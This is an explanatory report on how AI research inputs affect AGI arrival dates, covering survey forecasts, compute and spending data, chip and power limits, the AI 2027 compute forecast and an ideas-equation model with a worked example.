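# How research effort and concentrated resources affect when artificial general intelligence arrives

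## The question, the inputs and the terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all cognitive work at least as well as human professionals. Many of the largest AI organisations now treat it as a concrete target for the next decade, as Genewein, Franklin and colleagues observe in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). Some forecasters, including heads of AI laboratories, expect AGI within one to four years, while others expect it around the middle of the century or later. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline. A careful timeline is a probability distribution over arrival dates rather than a single year.

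Resources matter to the date because AI has advanced alongside rapid growth in the computing power, money and people behind it. AGI would presumably come at a different time if that growth sped up, a government gathered most of the chips into one project, or voters forced a halt to new data centres. We can usefully answer how different only if we ask how many years the AGI date moves when a given input changes by a given amount.

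Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, want forecasters to use conditional questions of this sort. They point out that an official can learn little from a bare probability about whether a particular decision would change it. Conditional questions also have the advantage of comparing two dates, because some mistakes affect both dates equally and cancel out. But the questions need to be more precise than people usually make them. "What if AI companies spent half as much?" could mean half as much for one year or half the growth in every year from now on, which would have very different effects. It also leaves open whether rivals would buy the chips instead.

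### How the definition moves the date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,714 estimated when unaided machines would be able to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047. On a separate question, 774 respondents estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

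The forecast dates for the two events are 69 years apart, although the events should be nearly the same. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task would almost certainly beat them at every job. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for the gap, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. And the people who answered about occupations first had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then to think of a job that would be among the last to go, which may have made them focus on jobs that are hard to automate.

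Sarma and colleagues explain the later date differently, because they read full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. This conflicts with the survey's wording, since both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility, not adoption. Some respondents may have ignored that instruction.

Even with the definition fixed, the phrasing of the question affects the forecast. Some respondents named the year by which they would give machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task, and their answers put that point 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers put it 34 years away. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the task and occupation questions as two wordings of the same question and pools the answers to get 2073. This is a defensible way to get a single number,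 though perhaps few of the respondents would have recognised it as their own view.

A newer round of the survey narrowed the gap but did not close it. AI Impacts, the research project that runs the survey, collected answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 under the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 50 per cent dates moved earlier, to 2042 for every task and 2098 for all occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site. About 10 per cent of the researchers invited replied. The sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

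Definitions of AGI also vary outside the surveys. Genewein and colleagues set AGI at roughly the median human level on cognitive tasks. Sarma and colleagues use "most economically valuable work" and also list stricter definitions that require matching the best human experts at virtually everything. The definition based on human professionals sets a level between the median person and the best expert. It excludes physical labour, which the surveys' "every task" includes, so the survey dates don't directly estimate when AGI in this sense will arrive.

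The arrival of artificial general intelligence here means the arrival of a capability. Sarma and colleagues distinguish that capability from the later deployment of such systems in widely used products, and from the still separate point when their effects show up in the economy. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. AI may spread much faster than that, but a forecaster who confuses these events can still shift a date by decades without changing any input.

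### Compute, money and researchers

Compute means computing work, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic additions and multiplications that chips carry out. The word also covers the chips themselves. Training compute (C) is the compute developers use to train one model. Experiment compute (E) is the compute they use to test ideas before and alongside the main training run. Researchers use these experiments to find better methods. Algorithmic progress (A) is the factor by which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result. If a new technique lets a model match last year's test score with a third of the compute, A has tripled.

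Research effort is the total of researchers, compute and money that go into advancing AI in a period. Adding the three together would double-count, because money buys the other two. Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute per dollar improves about 1.5-fold a year and that investment in computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Multiplied together, these give 3.75-fold annual growth, close to the 4-fold they report for the largest training runs. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied rates into sums, spending accounts for about 70 per cent of that growth. A collapse in investment would therefore affect AI research largely through a shortage of chips.

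Researchers depend on compute too, because most ideas in AI need testing on real models. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat new methods as the result of experiment compute. They track progress by the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. The assumption that new methods depend on experiment compute is contestable, as they acknowledge. If clever people or AI systems could keep improving methods without more chips, a compute shortage would cause a much shorter delay.

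The returns to research effort, written λ/β, measure how strongly research effort improves methods. They equal the growth rate of methods divided by the growth rate of research inputs, with both rates in logarithms. If inputs grow 4-fold a year, methods improve 4-fold a year when the ratio is 1 and 2-fold when it is one half.

Research effort also includes work by AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labour. That ratio measures effort rather than useful results, so it is not evidence that research there has sped up nearly sevenfold. However, a headcount of human staff now leaves out much of the work, and a company that wants more research labour can get some of it by buying chips.

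### Total effort, concentration and limits

Resource concentration is the share of these resources that one organisation or project controls, and it can change while the total stays the same. If five developers with equal stocks of chips each double their stock, the total doubles and each still holds a fifth. If they instead pool their chips in one joint project, the total doesn't change, but that project can train a model with five times the compute that any of them could have used alone. A crash programme is a large, centrally directed effort that spends heavily to reach one technical goal by an early date. Such programmes tend to raise both the total and the concentration, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which of the two produced the result.

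Growth in inputs can face hard or soft limits. Hard limits are physical or economic, such as chip output or power supply. Soft limits come from law, policy, public opposition or a developer's own restraint, and people can tighten or lift them. For example, a data centre might be delayed by a shortage of gas turbines, which is a hard limit, or by the lack of a planning permit, which is a soft one.

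Sarma and colleagues name five things that could cause another "AI winter", a dormant period in which research advances fall off: a technical plateau, compute bottlenecks, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulatory intervention. Compute bottlenecks and tighter credit are hard limits, while backlash and regulation are soft ones. A technical plateau fits neither group, since it would mean that AGI needs far more than anyone had assumed, or something else entirely. Their analysis largely assumes that investment and progress continue, though at varying rates, and the survey's task question asked respondents to assume no major disruption to science. Anyone using the survey's 2047 date therefore has to add any delay from a political halt separately.

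### A worked example

Effective compute (A × C) combines training compute and better methods in one number. A developer with 4 times the training compute, and methods that need a third as much compute for the same result, can do what would once have taken 12 times the compute. Genewein and colleagues multiply their two hardware figures by a 3-fold yearly improvement in methods, get 11.25, and round down to about 10-fold a year. They stress that the uncertainty is wide, and cite one estimate of a 6-fold gain from methods alone.

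Round numbers near these make a usable example. Suppose that AGI needs 1,000 times today's effective compute, that training compute grows 4-fold a year and that methods improve 3-fold. Effective compute then grows 12-fold a year, and the wait T is the time it takes to grow 1,000-fold:

12^T = 1,000, so T = ln 1,000 / ln 12 = 6.91 / 2.48 ≈ 2.8 years.

The 1,000 is invented. Nobody knows the true requirement, or whether any amount of effective compute would be enough without some new idea, and the 2.8 years is arithmetic and not a forecast. (Genewein and colleagues also mention a factor of 1,000, but theirs is the growth in effective compute by the end of the decade if present trends hold. It is not an estimate of what AGI takes.)

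If the developer's compute jumps 5-fold once and then grows as before, the developer saves the time that ordinary growth would have taken to produce the same increase. That time is ln 5 / ln 12, or about 0.65 years (eight months). The gain is small for five times the chips because effective compute grows 12-fold a year, so everyone else's ordinary growth soon covers a large head start.

A change in the growth rate works differently. Half of a 4-fold rate, in logarithms, is 2-fold, because two years at 2-fold make 4-fold, and half of a 3-fold rate is about 1.7-fold. With both rates halved, effective compute grows about 3.5-fold a year and the wait doubles to 5.6 years. The same two changes look like this for other invented requirements:

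| Effective compute needed, relative to today | Wait at 12-fold growth | Wait after a one-off 5-fold jump | Wait with growth rates halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 1.9 years | 1.2 years | 3.7 years |
| 1,000 times | 2.8 years | 2.1 years | 5.6 years |
| 10,000 times | 3.7 years | 3.1 years | 7.4 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 5.6 years | 4.9 years | 11.1 years |

The jump brings AGI forward by 0.65 years in every row, whatever the requirement, so a forecaster can estimate its effect while knowing almost nothing about how far away AGI is. The effect of slower growth does depend on the requirement, with a delay of 1.9 years in the first row and 5.6 in the last. If a forecaster spreads their guesses over all four rows, a one-off jump moves the whole distribution earlier by the same amount, while a change in growth stretches or compresses it.

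A jump saves the same eight months whether it comes now or a year from now, as long as it comes early enough for the whole boost to count. A slowdown, however, causes a longer delay the earlier it begins. If the halving starts after one year, with the requirement at 1,000, the delay is 1.8 years instead of 2.8.

All this assumes that methods slow down along with compute. If compute growth halves while methods go on improving 3-fold a year, effective compute still grows 6-fold a year and the wait is 3.9 years instead of 5.6. The same shortage of chips could therefore add anywhere from about one year to nearly three to the wait, depending on how much improvements in methods depend on more compute.

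The example also assumes constant growth rates, which may already be out of date. On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, published a study based on 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent at Anthropic. As Mother Jones reports in *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because AI models were helping. If both growth rates in the example doubled on a logarithmic scale, the wait would fall from 2.8 years to 1.4. But METR judged the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which do not necessarily rise at the same rate as effective compute, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to say exactly how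 much.

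## How much compute, money and staff go into AI, and how long growth can last

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about 5-fold a year since 2020 (90 per cent confidence interval 4-fold to 6-fold). This is a little faster than the 4-fold growth assumed in the worked example. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Data on closed models has been limited since early 2025, so the trend could have changed without outsiders noticing.

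Chips are easier to count than training runs, because chip makers report their sales and OpenAI has disclosed how much power its data centres draw. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the processing power of one Nvidia H100, which was the standard AI chip of 2024. By the end of 2025 chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and the world's stock had roughly tripled within the year. In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

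According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. One recent record holder, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing capacity of about 700,000 H100 chips, uses about 1.1 gigawatts (GW) of electricity and cost $35 billion.

The big cloud companies, or hyperscalers, pay for most of this. They spent $156 billion on capital investments in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects $770 billion for the whole year and more than $1 trillion for 2027. The AI developers' own compute budgets are smaller but growing faster. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion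 in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

Staff numbers are growing more slowly than compute. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, about 170 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, which reports on the company's filing for a stock market listing. OpenAI grew from about 300 people in 2021 to about 3,000 by March 2025, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. But these totals include salespeople and lawyers, and in March 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* noted a fast increase in advertised jobs bringing products to market. Research staff may therefore be growing more slowly than total staff. The number of machine learning papers has doubled roughly every two years, or grown about 1.4-fold a year,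 although most of their authors don't work on the largest models.

Staff pay is the hardest input to measure. Epoch AI could not separate Anthropic's staffing costs from its other expenses. Meta offered top researchers enormous pay packages in 2025, which suggests that such people are very scarce. Even so, AI companies spend most of their money on compute.

### Common errors in counting

The most common mistake is to count announced spending as if it had already bought something. Anthropic's filing lists $895 billion of spending commitments, almost all for compute and infrastructure, but these run until 2045, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*. At its third-quarter rate of spending, Anthropic would take about 22 years to spend that much. Counting chips sold similarly overstates the number in use, because installation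 takes time. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two.

Only part of capital spending goes into AI research. Some of it pays for data-centre leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). Many of the chips it buys do other work, such as choosing what appears in Instagram feeds. The five best-equipped AI developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute that year about evenly between research and serving customers. If the other four did the same, research and training at these five developers probably used less than a quarter of the world's AI compute.

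The split between compute for research and compute for serving customers depends on accounting. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI can't redirect to research. Whether an analyst counts such arrangements can change a developer's estimated compute by around 10 to 25 per cent, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

Changes in chip performance and prices can distort estimates of computing growth based on power or spending. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025, but its computing power quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. Spending can overstate growth when prices rise. The price of renting a chip for an hour rose by about 30 per cent in early 2026, and Anthropic has paid well above its usual rates for $5 billion of capacity on short contracts. Its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, but some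 of that reflects higher prices.

The H100-equivalent is also limited because it measures only raw processing speed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its compute grew 2.6-fold. Forecasts of how much AI labour will be available for research should use the first figure, and forecasts of how large training runs can become should use the second.

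### Who controls the compute

Ownership of AI chips is highly concentrated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, and that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent.

But the companies that own the chips often aren't the ones using them to develop AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, and Google rents out about half of its own or uses them to sell services. The amount of compute one developer can direct is a more useful measure for estimating when AGI will arrive. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025 and each developer's share of the 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably running.

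| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval | Share of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

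If installation takes two quarters instead of one, every share is a third higher. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap too much to say with confidence which had more. All five together used about 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone, which is roughly the most the leader could have gained by merging with the other four.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and become far more capable than humans by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much compute the scenario would need and whether the world could supply it. He predicted that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027, because the world's stock of compute would grow about 10-fold and the company's share of it about 4-fold.

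Dean estimated that chips would become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that factories would produce 1.65 times as many. Together these would increase the world's AI computing power about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027. He also expected the leader's share of that computing power to rise from about 5 per cent to between 15 and 20 per cent, as customers and investors moved towards the most advanced models. He used OpenAI as his example of the leader, estimating that it had 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. A 15 per cent share of 100 million would be 33 times that, and a 20 per cent share 43 times, so 40-fold growth is near the top of his range.

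So far the forecast has held up well:

| Measure | Dean's forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 18 million | 20 million sold, 12–16 million running |
| Leader's compute, around the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 1.6 million | 1.7 million (OpenAI) |
| Leader's compute spending, 2025 | $16 billion | $16 billion (OpenAI, from media reports) |
| Leader's compute spending, 2026 | $40 billion | about $50 billion planned (OpenAI) |
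| Leader's revenue, 2026 | $45 billion | $33 billion in nine months (Anthropic) |

OpenAI's compute would have to grow about 3.3-fold a year in 2026 and 2027 to complete the 40-fold increase. It grew faster than that in each of the previous two years. OpenAI's internal plans include a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 GW, and if chips keep improving as they have, OpenAI would be almost exactly on Dean's line. So far, however, it has confirmed only 1.9 GW, at the end of 2025.

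The forecast of how the leader would use its compute looks weaker, and Dean called that part exploratory. He guessed that in 2024 OpenAI used 40 per cent of its compute for training runs and 4 per cent for research experiments, and that the leader's share for experiments would rise to 35 per cent by late 2027. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. The two estimates separate training from experiments differently, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. But if experiments already take a large share, the leader can't speed up its research nearly as much by moving compute into them.

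Dean's factor of 4 also can't be repeated for long. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own compute every year while the world's stock triples. They would double their share in about two and a half years and hold about 80 per cent within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's.

### Chips and power

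Chip output already limits growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* records shortages in 2025 in advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and in the production of high-bandwidth memory, as Dean had predicted. Dean expected a tighter limit after 2027, when AI would need so much of the most advanced factory capacity that growth in chip output would fall from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

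That limit may arrive sooner. Dean thought AI chips would take up at most about 40 per cent of the relevant production lines by 2027, but 80,000 Hours estimates that they take up around half of the most advanced capacity in October 2026. These estimates may not cover quite the same lines. After one more doubling, output could grow only as fast as the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC builds new factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. On this account, ASML might be able to support only 20 per cent more chips a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30 per cent a year, compute would then grow about 1.5-fold a year. The 20 per cent figure rests mainly on one industry analyst's remarks, although the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has made a similar forecast.

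Power becomes a serious limit at about the same time. 80,000 Hours calculates that AI will use at least 4 per cent of American electricity by 2028 even if chip sales stay at their current level, and that another tenfold increase by 2030 would take it to 40 per cent. Other estimates for 2028 range from 3.5 to 8.4 per cent. AI companies can afford to outbid other customers for electricity, because a 1 GW data centre costs about $38 billion to build and only $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even if electricity were the whole operating cost, tripling its price would add less than $2 billion a year. Building the power plants is harder than paying for the electricity, because it takes years and requires skilled workers, permits and the consent of people who live nearby.

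### Lead times

The time needed to build things may slow growth even when nothing runs out. In an essay based on mid-2025 figures, Epoch AI argues that the wait between planning a project and using it gets longer as projects get bigger:

| Company's investment in compute | What the company must do | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About 6 months |
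| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Pay for major upgrades to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Pay for a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

The argument also depends on how investors behave. Nobody knows how much a thousand times more compute would earn, so investors are likely to pay for perhaps ten times more and see what the resulting products earn before deciding whether to continue. If each tenfold increase adds about a year to this wait, the delays add up. OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer waits would move the date to about 2035.

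The size of the effect is uncertain. The essay estimates the extra wait at about a year per tenfold increase in one place and eight months in another, and says the true figure might be four months. Data centres normally take one to two years to build, but builders can also work much faster. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days.

OpenAI's spending has since grown faster than the essay's 2.2-fold baseline. One likely reason is that a company can avoid waiting for a new data centre by renting an existing one. In 2026, for example, Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1 from xAI, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Companies lose that option once the leading ones use most of the world's compute, so lead times may matter most just as the leaders' shares of that compute stop growing.

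### Finance and researchers

Investors have also been less cautious than the essay assumed. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that lenders provided or promised for the plan, much of it before Anthropic's revenue took off. In the largest deal, a company set up for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys Google's AI chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which profits when more of these chips are sold, promises to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75 per cent interest on most of the protected debt and 8.5 per cent on the unprotected part. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely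 to be the immediate limit. Anthropic's finances are consistent with this, since it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

The Information takes the opposite view in its account of a panel on AI financing, calling capital the main bottleneck. It combines an estimate of up to $50 billion per gigawatt with a projection of 156 GW of demand by 2030, for a total cost of nearly $7 trillion. The panellists came from three smaller cloud companies, which presumably find it harder to borrow than Google does. But even the hyperscalers are near the limit of what they can fund from their own earnings. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected capital spending by the five largest to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

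Finance therefore looks more likely to limit growth from 2028 onward. Once the leading developers can't take a larger share of the world's chips, sustaining 4-fold growth would require more than doubling capital spending every year, even with better chips. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027, doubling it each year would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030.

The supply of researchers will probably be the last constraint to limit growth. 80,000 Hours expects the research workforce to keep growing easily until the end of the decade, then more slowly in the early 2030s. Current growth rates can't last much longer than that. If Anthropic's headcount kept growing by 170 per cent a year, the company would have about 280,000 employees by September 2030. AI systems could make up for some of the shortage of researchers, but they would add to the demand for chips. Anthropic states that its AI model Claude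 wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026.

### Does AGI come by about 2030 or become less likely?

Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours first published a forecast based on these limits in March 2025 and updated it in October 2026. He defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. He argues that AI improves because compute and research labour grow, so AGI is most likely to arrive while they are growing fastest. In his view, both can keep growing at roughly their present rates until at least 2028, but will run into limits between about 2028 and 2032. Either AI becomes good enough by then to fund its own growth and do much of its own research, or progress slows and the chance of AGI in each later year falls.

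If a forecaster has no idea how much more progress AGI requires and spreads their guesses evenly over a wide range, the chance of reaching AGI in any one year is proportional to that year's progress. Todd thinks that two years' worth of progress at today's pace would take three to five years if growth in compute slowed, and five to seven if growth in both compute and researchers slowed. A 10 per cent yearly chance at today's pace would therefore drop to between 4 and 7 per cent in the first case and to between 3 and 4 per cent in the second. That is a large fall, but it leaves a good deal of probability in the 2030s. Todd's own rough odds, if there is no major pause, are 40 per cent for transformative AI within the next few years, 30 per cent for a slower path that gets there before 2036, and 30 per cent for everything else. He adds that these can move by 25 percentage points depending on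 the day.

The even spread matters here. Someone who thinks AGI needs at least a million times more effective compute would think it very unlikely before 2030, and would expect the slowdown mostly to delay an already late date. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new idea that has little to do with compute would see no particular reason for the chance of its arrival to peak around 2030.

It is hard to dispute that present growth must end, at least for the leading companies, because part of it comes from taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't exceed 100 per cent. But growth in compute wouldn't stop suddenly if spending stopped rising. Suppose that annual additions to the world's compute have been growing 2.5-fold a year, and that spending then stays flat while chips keep improving by 30 per cent a year. If no chips wear out, the world's total compute would still grow about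 1.8-fold in the first year of flat spending and 1.6-fold in the second.

The date is easier to challenge, because AI revenue might pay for further growth. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number*. If that revenue only triples each year from about $100 billion in late 2026, it will reach about $8 trillion in 2030, roughly equal to capital spending that year if spending doubles annually from $1 trillion in 2027. Until 2030, though, spending would be well above revenue, and investors or the hyperscalers' other businesses would have to cover the difference.

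Anthropic's latest results give some support to both sides. Its revenue rose by about 145 per cent from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, but by only 47 per cent from the second to the third, when it reached $17 billion. Even the slower rate would more than quadruple revenue in a year. But costs also jumped, and the company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, and other reports on the filing. Mowshowitz believes growth has probably picked up again since, though the filing includes no figures for October.

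The argument that AI revenue can pay for continued growth has two further problems. First, Todd thinks that AI systems earning $10 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of the world's economic output, would probably be close to AGI already. If so, revenue can pay for growth through the 2030s mainly in cases where AGI was about to arrive anyway. Revenue of $1 trillion or $2 trillion, from AI that is very useful but still far from AGI, might keep growth going for another year or two. Second, a new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so one that investors pay for out of 2029's revenue would start producing in 2033 or 2034. To avoid a slowdown around 2030, TSMC and ASML would have to expand before the revenue arrives. TSMC's capital investment over the past five years totals about $150 billion, less than the hyperscalers would spend in four months at their rate in the first quarter of 2026.

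## How much progress extra compute and researchers buy

If growth in compute slows around 2030, the delay to AGI depends on how much progress in methods slows with it. Economists have long asked how much research it takes to keep other technologies improving at a steady rate. Most forecasts of AI research now borrow an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

### The ideas equation

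Applied to AI, the equation is

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of methods, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. E is the research input, which can be experiment compute, researchers' work or both. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to".

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much faster a field makes discoveries when more research goes on at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the research input doubles the rate of discovery. If λ is 0.5, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's work, doubling the input multiplies the rate by only about 1.4.

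The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become to find as methods get better. If β were zero, a fixed amount of research would improve methods by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the same research produces half the percentage improvement once methods are twice as good.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of methods, g_A:

g_A ∝ E^λ / A^β

For g_A to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. The top grows at λ times the growth rate of research inputs, g_E, and the bottom at β times the growth rate of methods. So λ × g_E = β × g_A, which gives the steady state:

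g_A = (λ/β) × g_E

If methods improve faster than this, the bottom of the fraction outgrows the top, and progress slows until both grow at the same rate again. In the worked example, compute grows 4-fold a year and methods improve 3-fold, so λ/β is ln 3 / ln 4, or about 0.79. Progress at a constant percentage rate therefore requires research inputs that keep growing, and a large but fixed research programme would make smaller and smaller percentage gains each year.

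The general evidence suggests that β is well above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites those results as evidence that steady improvement in such industries takes ever more research.

### From compute to time horizons

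Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use the ideas equation with experiment compute as the only research input. They also assume that the time horizon depends only on effective compute, and that training and experiments each take a constant share of research compute. Between 2019 and 2025, compute and the time horizon both grew at roughly constant rates. Under the paper's assumptions, this is possible only if each doubling of effective compute lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute.

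They tested part of this on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer used nearly the same methods but different amounts of training compute. If the theory is right, a logarithmic graph of time horizon against compute should show straight lines with the same slope for both families. A shared slope fitted the 30 data points fairly well, with an R² of 0.91 (1 is a perfect fit). Adjusting for the Llama models' training data, which Meta had not increased along with model size, raised the R² to 0.95. On the fitted slope, doubling effective compute lengthens the time horizon by about 37 per cent.

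The test has limits. The researchers inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. The test also checks only the link between training compute and time horizon, so it can't show whether better methods come from experiment compute, the assumption that matters most for a slowdown.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's 2025 projection of its own compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On that projection, AI that can complete one-month tasks with 50 per cent reliability arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the earlier trend would suggest. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay is seven years. The harder milestone is delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to come after compute growth slows. If the returns to compute also decline, as the levelling-off may indicate, the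 delays grow, from two years to seven for one-week tasks at 50 per cent reliability.

They also tried adding human researchers to the equation, with about two thirds of the weight on labour and one third on experiment compute. Halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The change is small despite labour's large weight, but this depends on OpenAI's staff growing only 1.6-fold a year. If AI systems made research labour grow 4-fold a year, and it kept growing at that rate after compute slowed, reducing compute growth from 4-fold to 2-fold a year would cut the growth of the time horizon by about a third under the same formula.

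Newer data fit the proportionality claim poorly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time of time horizons since 2024 at 89 days, or about 17-fold growth a year, compared with about 196 days, or 3.6-fold growth a year, for the whole period since 2019. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker found that OpenAI's research compute and its time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate. For that to hold since 2024, compute would also have needed to grow about 17-fold a year. The power used by OpenAI's data centres only roughly tripled in 2024 and again in 2025, and chips don't improve nearly fast enough to make up the difference. METR later lowered its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent, far too little to close the gap.

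The speed-up probably came partly from developers learning to train models to reason at length before answering. That change was equivalent to 10 times more pre-training compute (the compute for the first and usually largest stage of training), according to one estimate from Epoch AI. If the time horizon responds to effective compute as it did in the Llama and Qwen test, a 10-fold gain lengthens it less than 3-fold. But two years on the faster trend lengthen it about 20 times more than two years on the slower one. AI help with research may explain some of the rest, or the time horizon may respond more strongly to effective compute than the test suggested. If whatever caused the speed-up continues without more compute, a slowdown in compute growth will cause less delay than the 2033 forecast implies.

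### The worked example with a slowdown

In the worked example, cutting compute growth from 4-fold to 2-fold a year raises the wait from 2.8 years to 5.6 if methods slow in proportion, or to 3.9 if they don't slow at all. There are reasonable cases in between:

| What happens to methods | Yearly improvement after the slowdown | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| They slow in proportion at once | 1.7-fold | 5.6 years |
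| They slow in proportion, but gradually | Falls from 3-fold towards 1.7-fold | 5.1 years |
| They depend on labour for two thirds of research input, and staff grow 1.6-fold a year | 2.2-fold | 4.7 years |
| They don't slow | 3-fold | 3.9 years |

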